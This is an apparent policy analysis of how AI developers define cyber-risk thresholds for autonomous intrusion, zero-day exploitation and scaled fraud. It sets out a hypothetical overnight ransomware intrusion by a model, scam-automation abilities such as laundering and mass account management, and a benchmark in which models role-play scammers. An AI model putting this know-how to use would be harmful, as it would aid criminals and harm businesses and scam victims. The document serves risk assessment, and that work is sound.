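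The Frontier Model Forum admits that its members have no common measure of best practice. It suggests that the industry may need to agree on what "state of the art" security means, but doesn't propose a standard.

Existing standards could fill some of the gap. OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It also undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which auditors examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Outsiders can ask for the certificate or the audit report, which makes these standards easier to check than an undefined adjective. But ISO 27001 largely lets organisations choose controls to suit their own risks, so two certified companies can have very different defences.

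More prescriptive lists would work better. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme sets requirements in five areas, including a 14-day limit for installing updates that fix serious flaws. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, sorts 153 safeguards into three cumulative groups. It recommends the smallest group, with 56 basic measures, for every organisation, and the largest, with all 153, for organisations that face skilled attackers. A developer could use the smallest group to define a small company's "typical" security, the middle group for "reasonably hardened" and the full set for "hardened". Neither Meta nor OpenAI refers to these lists in its cyber thresholds.

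Checklists also have a weakness, because they record what a company has installed rather than how hard it is to break in. A developer could instead define the target by how much human work it takes to break in. Meta already does this for zero-day vulnerabilities: its scenario concerns flaws that expert teams would need at least a month to find. A similar rule for intrusion might specify a network that a professional team would need three weeks to take over without frontier AI. The rule would be expensive to apply, because people would have to attack each test network before the model did. But it would measure difficulty directly, and developers could compare results from very different networks.

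### Whether the attack must go unnoticed

Neither Meta's 2025 wording for Cyber 1 nor its 2026 scenario mentions detection. However, the ability listed beside the 2026 scenario is to run an intrusion "without triggering detections". Meta's example of a test result that would make a model high-risk is a completed attack that sets off no alerts from standard defences. On detection, the test is therefore stricter than the scenario.

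OpenAI doesn't require an intrusion to be stealthy. Its examples for Tier 2, which corresponds to High, include both "long-running stealthy" and "short-running aggressive" campaigns. Anthropic's entry in the Forum's table comes from an older policy and lists "hard-to-detect network intrusions" as one of several examples.

The importance of stealth depends on the attacker's goal. A spy who wants to read a company's secrets for years has to stay hidden. A ransom attacker eventually has to reveal the attack to demand payment, so they only have to finish before the defenders respond. An alert only stops an attack if someone notices it, understands it and shuts the intruder out.

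A definition that requires the model to trigger no alerts would miss a model that triggers them but works very fast. That would be a serious gap, because the Forum cites speed as one reason to worry about autonomous attacks. A better condition would be that the model achieves its goal before defenders can stop it. Meta used a similar condition in 2025 for zero-day vulnerabilities, which the model had to exploit "before defenders can find and patch them".

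### One intrusion under each wording

Suppose a 500-person company has installed every update, requires multi-factor authentication and runs standard monitoring software. A criminal tells a model to hold the company to ransom. The model starts from outside the network at 10 p.m. and has locked the company's files by 6 a.m. The monitoring software raises an alert at 2 a.m., but nobody sees it until staff arrive at 8:30 a.m. The model pauses once to get the criminal's yes-or-no approval of its plan. It uses no zero-day exploits and no new methods, and the company loses $5 million.

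| Wording | Is the target protected enough? | Does the human decision matter? | Does the alert matter? | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1, 2025 | Probably | Yes, because automation must be "complete" | No | Not on a strict reading |
| Cyber 1, 2026 | Yes | No | Not in the scenario, but it would fail Meta's example test | Only if the loss is "significant" |
| OpenAI High | Probably | No, because one approval is a minor bottleneck | No | Probably |
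| OpenAI Critical, intrusion half | Unclear | Probably not, because the approval adds no guidance | No | No, because the strategy is not novel |

Read strictly, the 2025 text would keep the model outside Cyber 1 because of one approval click, even though the criminal could have approved everything in advance. A sensible assessor would probably ignore the click. If an expert had spent three hours getting the model past an obstacle, the 2025 wording would rightly exclude the attack, because the model could not have finished alone. The need for expert help would also weaken the case for High. The 2026 wording might still cover the attack, because the model would remain a material factor.

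For Cyber 1 in 2026, the main uncertainty is whether the loss would be large enough. Losing $5 million could ruin a 500-person company, but it is far smaller than the catastrophes in other definitions. The same model could presumably attack other companies, and 200 such attacks would cost $1 billion. But Meta's scenario describes the compromise of "an environment", so it is unclear whether Meta would add the losses together. The model must also save significant cost or time. Some human ransomware crews already go from first access to locked files within a day, so finishing overnight may not save much time, in which case the model would have to reduce the cost.

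The case for High is stronger because OpenAI's concern at that level is the number of attacks. If one criminal can approve dozens of plans a night, the model has removed most of the human labour that used to limit the operation. Under the Tier 2 description, the model also gives substantial help to "small organizations", which would fit a small criminal gang.

The attack does not meet the Critical intrusion definition, mainly because it contains nothing new. OpenAI's examples of novel operations involve new zero-day vulnerabilities or new ways of controlling machines after a break-in. If the model had found an unknown flaw during the night and built its attack on that flaw, the strategy might count as novel, and the next question would be whether the company was "hardened" or only "reasonably hardened". If the criminal had chosen the model's route instead of approving it, the model would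 no longer have been working from the goal alone.

The 2 a.m. alert did not change the outcome because nobody was there to act on it. If a security team had been on duty overnight and able to respond within an hour, the company could have shut the model out at 3 a.m., three hours before it finished, and there would have been no end-to-end attack under any of the wordings.

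## Defining zero-day exploitation before a patch exists

The model that locked the 500-person company's files used familiar methods. If it had also had an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability, the updates the company carefully installed would not have blocked that exploit. Every other company running the same program would have been exposed too. Meta, OpenAI and Amazon all have thresholds that cover newly discovered flaws, but they differ on how much a model must do with a flaw after finding it.

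### From finding a flaw to using it widely

Discoveries are easy to overcount. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours checking five flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had reported as confirmed, and was left with one flaw of low severity.

A working exploit is harder to produce. Many flaws only make a program crash, and the attacker has to turn that crash into something useful, such as control of the machine. Modern software has built-in defences designed to prevent this.

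Making an exploit reliable is a further step. An exploit that works once in fifty attempts is enough to convince a software maker that a flaw is dangerous, but an attacker who tried it on a real target might crash the program dozens of times first, giving the defenders plenty of warning.

To use an exploit at scale, an attacker also has to find vulnerable machines, cope with different versions of the software and do something worthwhile with each machine before anyone reacts. For example, access to ten thousand servers is worth much less to a criminal gang that can negotiate only five ransoms at a time than to one that can negotiate hundreds.

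If a developer set its threshold at discovering zero-day vulnerabilities, it would cover nearly every tool that defenders want. A developer that waited until exploits were used at scale might act only after the damage had begun. Most published definitions fall between these two points.

### Meta's two versions of Cyber 2

In 2025, Meta defined its "Cyber 2" outcome as the "Automated discovery and reliable exploitation" of critical zero-day vulnerabilities in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". The 2026 definition begins the same way, but Meta replaced the condition about defenders with a requirement that the exploitation result in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

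The threat scenarios changed less. Both versions concern flaws that expert human teams would need a month or more, on average, to find. In 2025 the software also had to use "all best-practice exploit mitigations", built-in defences that make flaws hard to exploit. The 2026 scenario covers any popular software, including programs with weak defences. As with Cyber 1, Meta now compares costs with what is feasible without frontier AI instead of with black-market prices.

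The outcome of the 2025 race depended on who was defending the software as well as on the model. Suppose a model needs a week to find and exploit a flaw in a popular browser. If the browser's maker has an equally good model and has been scanning its own code for months, the attacker may find nothing left to exploit. But if the flaw is in a program maintained by two volunteers, the attacker will probably exploit it before they fix it. The same model could therefore be over the threshold for one program and under it for another, and it could drop back under as defenders improved.

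That describes the danger fairly, but a tester can't reproduce it in a laboratory because the result depends on what thousands of software makers do after the model's release. Meta also didn't specify whether defenders succeed when the maker releases a patch or when its customers install it.

The month of expert work measures how hard a flaw is to find, so it doesn't change when defenders get faster. It is still hard to estimate, because a tester has to judge how long people would have needed to find something that no person has found. The flaw's age doesn't show how hard it is to find, since a mistake can survive for twenty years either because it is subtle or because nobody looked. Testers could use old flaws whose discoverers recorded their hours, but a model may have read about those during training. Meta doesn't say how large the expert team is, and the month excludes the time needed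 to write an exploit.

The new cost comparison has a similar problem. Exploit brokers have sometimes published their prices, as Zerodium did in 2019 when it offered up to $2.5 million for a method of taking over Android phones. But nobody publishes what the same work would cost if frontier AI didn't exist, and that will get harder to estimate as security researchers come to depend on AI tools.

The 2026 outcome mentions casualties and losses, but the scenario under it does not. Meta rates a model by its contribution to scenarios, so on a literal reading a model could reach the high threshold by finding difficult flaws cheaply, even if no disaster was expected. Meta's example of a high-risk test result largely closes this gap because it requires an agent to exploit a "critical vulnerability" in popular code, which Meta defines as one whose exploitation would plausibly lead to widespread casualties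 or significant loss.

The example test is less demanding than the outcome in other ways. The agent needs only one working exploit, so it doesn't have to succeed reliably. Meta also doesn't say that the flaw must be previously unknown or that experts would have needed a month to find it. A less demanding test is useful as a warning, because Meta would have to add safeguards before a model could do everything that Cyber 2 describes.

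### OpenAI's and Amazon's wordings

The part of OpenAI's High threshold that covers software flaws refers to automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". These don't have to be zero-days, which may be an advantage. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017, about two months before WannaCry. A threshold restricted to zero-days would miss a model that could repeat either attack on machines whose owners had not installed the patch.

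At the Critical level, the model must develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems on its own. OpenAI probably means that the model's abilities must extend to the gravest flaws, although the literal wording would also require exploits for trivial ones. It gives no number for "many", but the evidence it described when it rated Astra Critical concerned a browser and an operating system, so it evidently doesn't require a long list of targets.

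The Critical wording covers developing the exploits and doesn't require the model to attack anyone with them. OpenAI's stated reason for the threshold is broader, a catastrophe that follows from "finding and executing" exploits "for all software". It makes sense to set the threshold below the disaster, but there is a large gap between the "many" systems in the threshold and the "all software" in the stated reason.

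OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) defined High differently, applying the term to models that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or that meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. A remote exploit works over a network, without prior access to the machine.

The December restatement is stricter than the framework about the flaw and its target, but looser about automation. A model that automatically attacks thousands of neglected servers through flaws with published patches could reach High under the framework because it removes a bottleneck to large-scale operations, but it develops no zero-day exploits and its targets are not well defended. A model that produces a single remote zero-day exploit for a well-defended server, with an expert's guidance, fits the restatement much better than the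 framework because it hasn't automated or scaled anything.

The December description also brings High closer to Critical. Both now involve zero-day exploits against strong defences, and the remaining differences are the number of systems, the range of severity and the absence of human help. OpenAI didn't present the description as an amendment and was still using the framework's wording in August 2026, so the framework is the better guide to the company's commitments.

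A model reaches Amazon's only cyber threshold by giving a moderately skilled person enough help to "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation. Amazon compares the model with publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. It doesn't specify how well protected the software must be or how long an expert would need to find the flaw. Because the test depends on who gains the ability, a model that lets someone with an undergraduate's knowledge find flaws that professionals already find every week could reach Amazon's threshold but not Meta's. The reverse could be true of a model that helps only elite teams.

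| Wording | Discovery | Working exploit | Reliable use | Use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes in the outcome, no in the example test | Only if the harm depends on it |
| OpenAI High, framework | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, because the model must help to scale operations |
| OpenAI High, December 2025 | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | No |
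| OpenAI Critical | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Exploits for many systems, but no actual attacks |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

All six wordings require an exploit, so finding flaws alone would not reach any of these thresholds. The thresholds therefore allow the defensive programmes that developers now run. Results from these programmes also show how quickly software makers can patch the flaws AI finds.

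### What AI has found for defenders

AI systems found very few unknown flaws until recently. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, attributes the first such discovery to Google's Project Zero in 2024 and puts reported totals in the single or double digits for most of 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500.

Google announced in July 2025 that its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before attackers could use it. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and they were preparing to exploit it. Google also built an agent called CodeMender to write patches, and by October 2025 CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI's equivalent, Aardvark, scans code and proposes a patch for each flaw it finds. When OpenAI described it in December 2025, Aardvark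 was in private testing and had already found new flaws in open-source software.

The largest public record comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gave selected organisations access to Mythos to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity within about six weeks. Anthropic also reports flaws directly to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers, and publishes running totals for this work (Anthropic, 2026).

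| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The rows don't form a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws reached maintainers through the security firms. Some of the rest were duplicates or had already been reported, but Anthropic says many real flaws had not been reported because it and its partners lacked the capacity.

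Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November. The Cloud Security Alliance noted that the figure was 6% in May, or 97 of 1,596. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws that Anthropic reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower if many of the early reports were duplicates.

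Critics have read the record more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones since September. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and its figure comes from the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen points out that the total of 629 also includes patches for flaws that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details.

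The public figures probably understate the number of fixes, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without appearing in Anthropic's totals. Other groups are also working on open-source flaws. Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 of them by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

### Does the patch arrive in time?

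Organisations often take weeks to install a patch. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that attackers were known to be using in internet-facing devices, such as those that let employees connect from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, taking a median of 32 days. Attackers were often faster. VulnCheck found that 32% of the flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they became public.

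Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw on 1 March and the maker releases a patch on 20 March. An attacker's model produces an exploit on 5 April, and it takes until 21 April for half of the customers to install the patch. When the exploit appears, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, and the defenders have succeeded on the narrower reading of Meta's 2025 wording, but more than half of the customers are still exposed.

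If defenders win the race only when customers have installed the patch, human attackers already beat them regularly, so a model's win would be weak evidence of what it has added. If they win once the patch is released, the condition adds little to the word "zero-day", which already means that no fix exists. Meta therefore lost less than it might seem by removing this condition. The month of expert work better distinguishes an unusual model from an ordinary attacker.

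The drawback of removing the race is that the new wording doesn't mention defenders. Two models could find equally difficult flaws for the same money, one in software that updates itself overnight and the other in hospital equipment that engineers update once a year. The second model is more dangerous, but Meta's scenario doesn't distinguish between them. Meta could restore the idea in a measurable form by asking whether a model produces a working exploit sooner than half of the affected users normally install a fix. Surveys like Verizon's could supply the typical installation time.

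### Who gains from faster discovery

Defenders arguably have an advantage because fixes are permanent. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, every customer who updates is protected from it, while attackers have to keep finding new ones. Makers can also scan their code before releasing it, which gives them a head start. If different AI models tend to find the same flaws, a defender who searches first can fix the ones an attacker would have found.

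Some evidence supports this. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports after scanning nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in a single release. VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. This is encouraging, but it isn't conclusive because some attacks go unnoticed and Anthropic keeps the details of most flaws secret while maintainers work on them.

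The opposing argument is that AI has made finding flaws much faster without doing the same for fixing them. The Cloud Security Alliance contrasts tools that work at machine speed with maintainers who work at human speed. Each report takes the maintainer time to review, even when it is wrong. Of 34 later reports to curl that VulnCheck examined, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Claude also tends to overstate the danger. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, it rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

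A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maker fixed. Delays in installing the patch matter more when a model can write exploits quickly, because attackers can use those exploits on computers that haven't been updated.

The main question is how often separate searchers find the same flaw. VulnCheck warned that others would find flaws that Anthropic left waiting. Its better evidence is that it found several patches that predated Anthropic's reports, and it noted that the security firm AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also took a rise in duplicates from two to 1,670 as confirmation, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as two of the company's own findings that turned out to be the same bug, so the rise doesn't show whether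 other searchers found the same flaws.

Rediscovery helps whichever side acts on a flaw first. This favours Firefox, whose maker has a large security team and can send updates directly to users. But if a volunteer project has forty unread reports, an attacker with a similar model could find the same forty flaws. Faster discovery therefore seems to help defenders when patches reach users quickly and attackers otherwise, so a single judgment for all software would be misleading.

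### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public.

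On 2 December, the US National Security Agency issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But in a joint statement that day, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

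A program's maker can patch an ordinary vulnerability, but a mathematical weakness is a flaw in the algorithm's design, so it may be present even when the program works as intended. Every affected browser, server and device has to switch to a different algorithm, and two machines can use the new one to communicate only if both support it. The US post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own adoption of these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

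Both versions of Cyber 2 refer to vulnerabilities "in current popular software". Read strictly, this would exclude weaknesses in the algorithms themselves, though a more generous reading would include them because popular software uses the algorithms and inherits their weaknesses. The discoveries probably meet the month-of-expert-work test, because cryptographers spend years attacking an algorithm before the world relies on it. They would also fit the 2025 race well, since an attacker with a practical method could use it until the migration was complete.

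Amazon's "new, high-value vulnerabilities" doesn't mention software and fits the discoveries more naturally. But researchers at two leading AI companies made these discoveries, and Amazon's threshold concerns what a moderately skilled person could do. OpenAI's "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" could also cover a flaw in an algorithm if the attack were practical. Its Critical wording fits awkwardly because "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" describes a collection of separate flaws, while one broken algorithm could expose many hardened systems at once.

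All of these wordings also require exploitation, and the companies have announced weaknesses without saying that either model produced a usable attack. The public facts don't show that a model has crossed any of the thresholds. The joint statement doesn't mention the companies' safety frameworks, but it says that both are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This suggests that they regard the ability as dangerous whether or not a threshold covers it.

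The most serious gap concerns encrypted messages that an attacker records today and reads years later, once a method of breaking the encryption becomes practical. The attacker can do this without running an exploit on the victim's computer, and moving to a new algorithm can't protect messages that have already been copied. That harm would be irremediable in Meta's sense, but it fits poorly with a scenario about exploiting software flaws. A threshold that covered weaknesses in "software, protocols or cryptographic algorithms", and considered how long defenders would need to replace them, would deal with most of the problem.

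## Defining mass fraud, and deciding whether it belongs

A fraudster doesn't have to break any software, because the victim hands over the money. Patches and stronger encryption therefore do little to stop fraud. Most developers leave fraud out of their cyber thresholds, but Meta includes it under the label "Cyber 3".

### Meta's two versions of Cyber 3

In 2025, Meta defined Cyber 3 as "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams". Its example was pig butchering, a scam named after the practice of fattening an animal before slaughter. Interpol prefers the term "romance baiting", which is kinder to the victims. The scammer wins the victim's trust and recommends an investment. The victim then pays into a fake trading site, sees imaginary profits, and often pays in much more before discovering that they can't withdraw anything.

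To reach the 2025 threshold, a model had to automate every stage of this kind of scam, for much less than criminals charge for the same services on the black market. Meta listed the stages as grooming the victim, evading attempts to block the scam's infrastructure, coordinating across platforms, and moving funds.

Meta replaced that "and" with "and/or" in 2026. A model that automates only the messages, or only the laundering, can now qualify if it lets criminals run scams on a significantly larger scale, for much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI. The examples now also include phishing and impersonation, which can be over in minutes, so the scenario covers more than the "long form" fraud in the accompanying outcome.

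Meta now describes the outcome as "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" and has added extortion to the causes. It doesn't explain how a scam would cause casualties. Extortion is the most likely way. The FBI linked at least 20 suicides between October 2021 and March 2023 to criminals who had obtained sexual images of minors and demanded money. But twenty deaths would not meet California's threshold of more than 50, and Meta doesn't specify whether it would count suicides.

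The change from "widespread" damage to "significant" loss matters less than it seems, because the 2026 scenario still requires "Significantly scaled scam flows". A single theft can cause significant loss without widespread damage, but it probably wouldn't meet that requirement. In early 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues.

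### Moving money and running accounts

In 2025, the ability Meta listed for Cyber 3 was carrying out long tasks with websites and other tools. That ability is very general, and a good office assistant needs it too. In 2026, Meta replaced it with two abilities that are much more specific to crime.

One is automated handling of money, in which the AI would move funds through chains of bank accounts, payment services and cryptocurrency wallets, adapting to banks' controls against money laundering. Scam centres could then process stolen money faster than they could manually, with little human intervention.

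The other is automated account management, in which the AI would create and run "tens of thousands" of realistic social media and financial accounts, get them past verification, and use them to approach victims around the world at once.

Meta (2026) disabled more than 150,000 accounts associated with scam centres in Southeast Asia during one operation with law enforcement agencies. Criminals can therefore already run accounts in these numbers if they have enough workers. A small group doing so with "minimal human intervention" would be new, so a test should measure that part of Meta's description.

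Neither of these abilities involves persuading anyone, which is a sensible choice if conversation isn't what limits the scammers. Suppose a gang's staff can talk to 200 victims a month, but its launderers can handle payments from only 50. A model that let the staff talk to 2,000 victims a month would not increase the gang's income, but one that doubled its laundering capacity would double that income.

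### A procedure instead of a score

Meta publishes numerical tests for intrusion and zero-day exploitation. A model that solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking puzzles in every category, given ten attempts at each, stays at the "moderate or lower" level.

For fraud, Meta has published only a procedure for assessing the risk. Its staff and outside experts study current scams to find the largest bottlenecks and judge whether AI could plausibly remove them. For each relevant ability, Meta then builds a test and chooses the score at which a model would count as high-risk.

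Fraud is harder to test for than hacking. Security researchers have been writing hacking puzzles for decades, but nobody has an equivalent collection for money laundering, and a realistic test might involve deceiving real banks. Even so, outsiders can't tell in advance what result would make Meta hold back a model, and the procedure doesn't require Meta to choose the passing score before it sees the model's results.

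### What Meta tested in 2026

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April, describes the first use of this procedure. Meta hired Charlemagne Labs to analyse the economics of major types of scam, including pig butchering and targeted phishing. The company found that the largest opportunities for AI to help scammers lay outside conversation, in areas such as automated hacking and automated research on victims.

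Meta nevertheless tested conversation, because its existing tests didn't cover it. In each of 852 scenarios, the model played a scammer trying to get a victim to do something such as click a link or install software. The scenarios covered eight types of victim and seven categories of scam. Another AI model played the victim, with secret instructions to be sceptical. An AI judge scored how believable the scammer was, how consistent its story was, and how many turns it kept up a plausible conversation.

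Meta combined the three scores, each out of 100, into a geometric mean, which means multiplying them and taking the cube root. A weak result on one measure therefore pulls the total down sharply. A scammer that scored 90 for believability, 90 for consistency and 20 for persistence would get about 54 instead of the ordinary average of 67:

∛(90 × 90 × 20) ≈ 54.5

| Model | Score in April 2026 | Share of scam requests it complied with |
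|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, without system safeguards | 57.3 | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.0 | 92.3% |
| GLM-5 | 52.5 | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 | 47.2 | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41.2 | 100% |

Meta concluded that Muse Spark was roughly level with, or slightly better than, open-source models that scammers could already use. It judged, partly from Charlemagne's cost analysis, that such a small improvement would not produce the "step change" in scam operations needed for Cyber 3. With system safeguards on, Meta's AI assistant complied with only 0.1% to 0.4% of the scam requests.

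The narrow lead over Kimi is weak evidence of a real difference. A length limit cut off half of Kimi's responses, which probably lowered its score, and Muse Spark faced a newer version of the AI victim and judge than its rivals did. The five-turn limit on each conversation is a bigger problem, because Cyber 3 is mainly about relationships that a scammer maintains for weeks, and this test measured little more than the opening approach. The test was also text-only, so it couldn't measure the kind of impersonation that fooled Arup's employee.

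In July, Meta used the same benchmark for Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 5.1. Meta doesn't explain the drop from 57.3. The new model may have refused far more often, but Meta says the score covers only requests that a model didn't refuse. Meta also describes the comparison models as open-weight, but its chart shows GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are all closed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests that refusals affected the July scores. It scored 13.7, close to the 13.1% of scam requests that it had complied with in April. If Meta counted each refusal as a zero, the July test mostly measured whether models would comply with requests to run a scam, and a model might be much more capable of fraud than its score implies if a criminal got round its safeguards.

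The July report does not rate Cyber 3 separately. Yet Charlemagne had found that automated hacking helped scammers more than conversation did, and Muse Spark 1.1 was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Its success rate on one set of professional-level puzzles rose from 65% to 93%. Given Meta's account of the bottlenecks, the danger from fraud could have increased even as the fraud score fell. Neither report includes a dedicated test of laundering money or running tens of thousands of accounts, the two abilities Meta named in its framework.

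### How other developers deal with deception

The nearest equivalent to Cyber 3 is the harmful manipulation level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" while interacting with people in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result.

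Google defines its threshold by the method of influence, while Meta defines its own by the damage from a particular crime. A model that talked thousands of people out of their savings might reach Google's threshold, and so might one that persuaded people to refuse medical treatment, which involves no theft. A model that only laundered money for human scammers could reach Meta's Cyber 3 without manipulating anyone.

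Google calls its level "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends the same security for a model that reaches this level as for one that reaches its cyber threshold. Its reasons for not going further are that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself, presumably through public warnings and greater scepticism. Both reasons apply to scams, though public warnings do little to help romance scam victims who already believe they are in love.

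OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, a description that would also fit a highly skilled con artist. OpenAI had also tested something close to fraud in a game called MakeMePay, where one AI model tried to persuade another to give it some of an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment 57% of the time, according to the system card OpenAI published in February 2025.

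OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. These measures mainly address political influence. Like persuasion, fraud fits awkwardly into OpenAI's framework because neither usually causes sudden or irreversible harm on the scale the framework requires.

European rules partly reverse the decision. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a specified systemic risk alongside cyber offence, so OpenAI and Google, which signed the Code, have to assess manipulation too. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

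Anthropic's catastrophic risk policy has no fraud threshold, but its usage policy prohibits fraud and phishing, and the company bans customers it catches doing either. This lets a developer act against a single scammer without first deciding whether the losses amount to a catastrophe. Microsoft's framework takes a middle position by including phishing at its "medium" level.

Companies that leave fraud out of their frameworks may still take it seriously. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI joined Meta in signing a voluntary accord against online scams (Meta, 2026). The accord covers scams in general and doesn't commit the companies to delaying a model that would make scams easier.

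Usage rules work only when the developer can see what customers are doing. If the developer releases the model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model, scammers can use it on their own computers and remove its refusals. The developer can't ban them, so its last real chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to release the weights.

### How much fraud there is, and how much AI adds

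Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, and the FBI attributed about 83% of that to fraud. Investment fraud alone cost $6.6 billion. Meta's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* (2025) notes that people aged 60 and over lost $4.8 billion. The FBI recorded only about $12.5 million in ransomware losses, although that leaves out lost business, repairs and attacks that companies never reported.

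Worldwide estimates are larger and less certain. In 2024, the United States Institute of Peace, a research body funded by Congress, estimated that scam syndicates of the kind based in Southeast Asia were stealing about $64 billion a year. The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run scams.

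None of these totals separates scams that used AI from scams that didn't. Controlled studies give a better idea of what AI could add.

The closest match to Cyber 3 is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues. They interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and found that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that a language model could take over. In the study's week-long experiment, participants chatted with an AI and with human operators without knowing which was which. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

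This experiment is much better evidence about long-form fraud than a five-turn conversation between two machines. It is still far from a real scam, because it was small, no participants handed over their savings, and it lasted only a week, which is short for pig butchering.

The 87% figure also allows a rough estimate of how far automated conversation could take a scam operation. If AI did that share of the work for almost nothing, the same staff could concentrate on the remaining 13% and handle nearly eight times as many victims:

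1 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

That is an upper limit, because it assumes that victims are plentiful and that staff can switch freely between jobs. To exceed it, the gang would also have to automate some of the remaining work. Meta's two abilities are relevant to automating that work.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues, 2024) tested targeted phishing on 101 people. The click rate was 12% for a generic message, 54% for personal messages from human experts, 54% for those from an AI working alone, and 56% for those from an AI with human help. With only about 25 people per group, the true rate for the AI working alone could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower, so the experiment can't show that AI equals an expert. But it is strong evidence that an AI working alone beats a generic message, and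 the AI can research thousands of people at a cost experts couldn't match.

A later test with less personal emails produced a much lower rate. In 2025, Heiding worked with Reuters to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. A click is only the first step towards a loss, but at that rate a million emails would still produce about 110,000 clicks.

Scammers already use AI. Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes scammers who used generative AI to expand fake offers to rehome pets. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered Claude as a tool for writing emotionally convincing messages for romance scams. These cases show that scammers find AI useful, but not how much more money they make by using it.

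Potential victims also use AI. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) mentions a tool that warns people in Southeast Asia in real time about possible fraud. OpenAI's ratio doesn't show whether scammers or potential victims benefit more, because one scammer can contact thousands of people, and those most at risk may never think to ask a chatbot.

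### Whether fraud belongs in a safety framework

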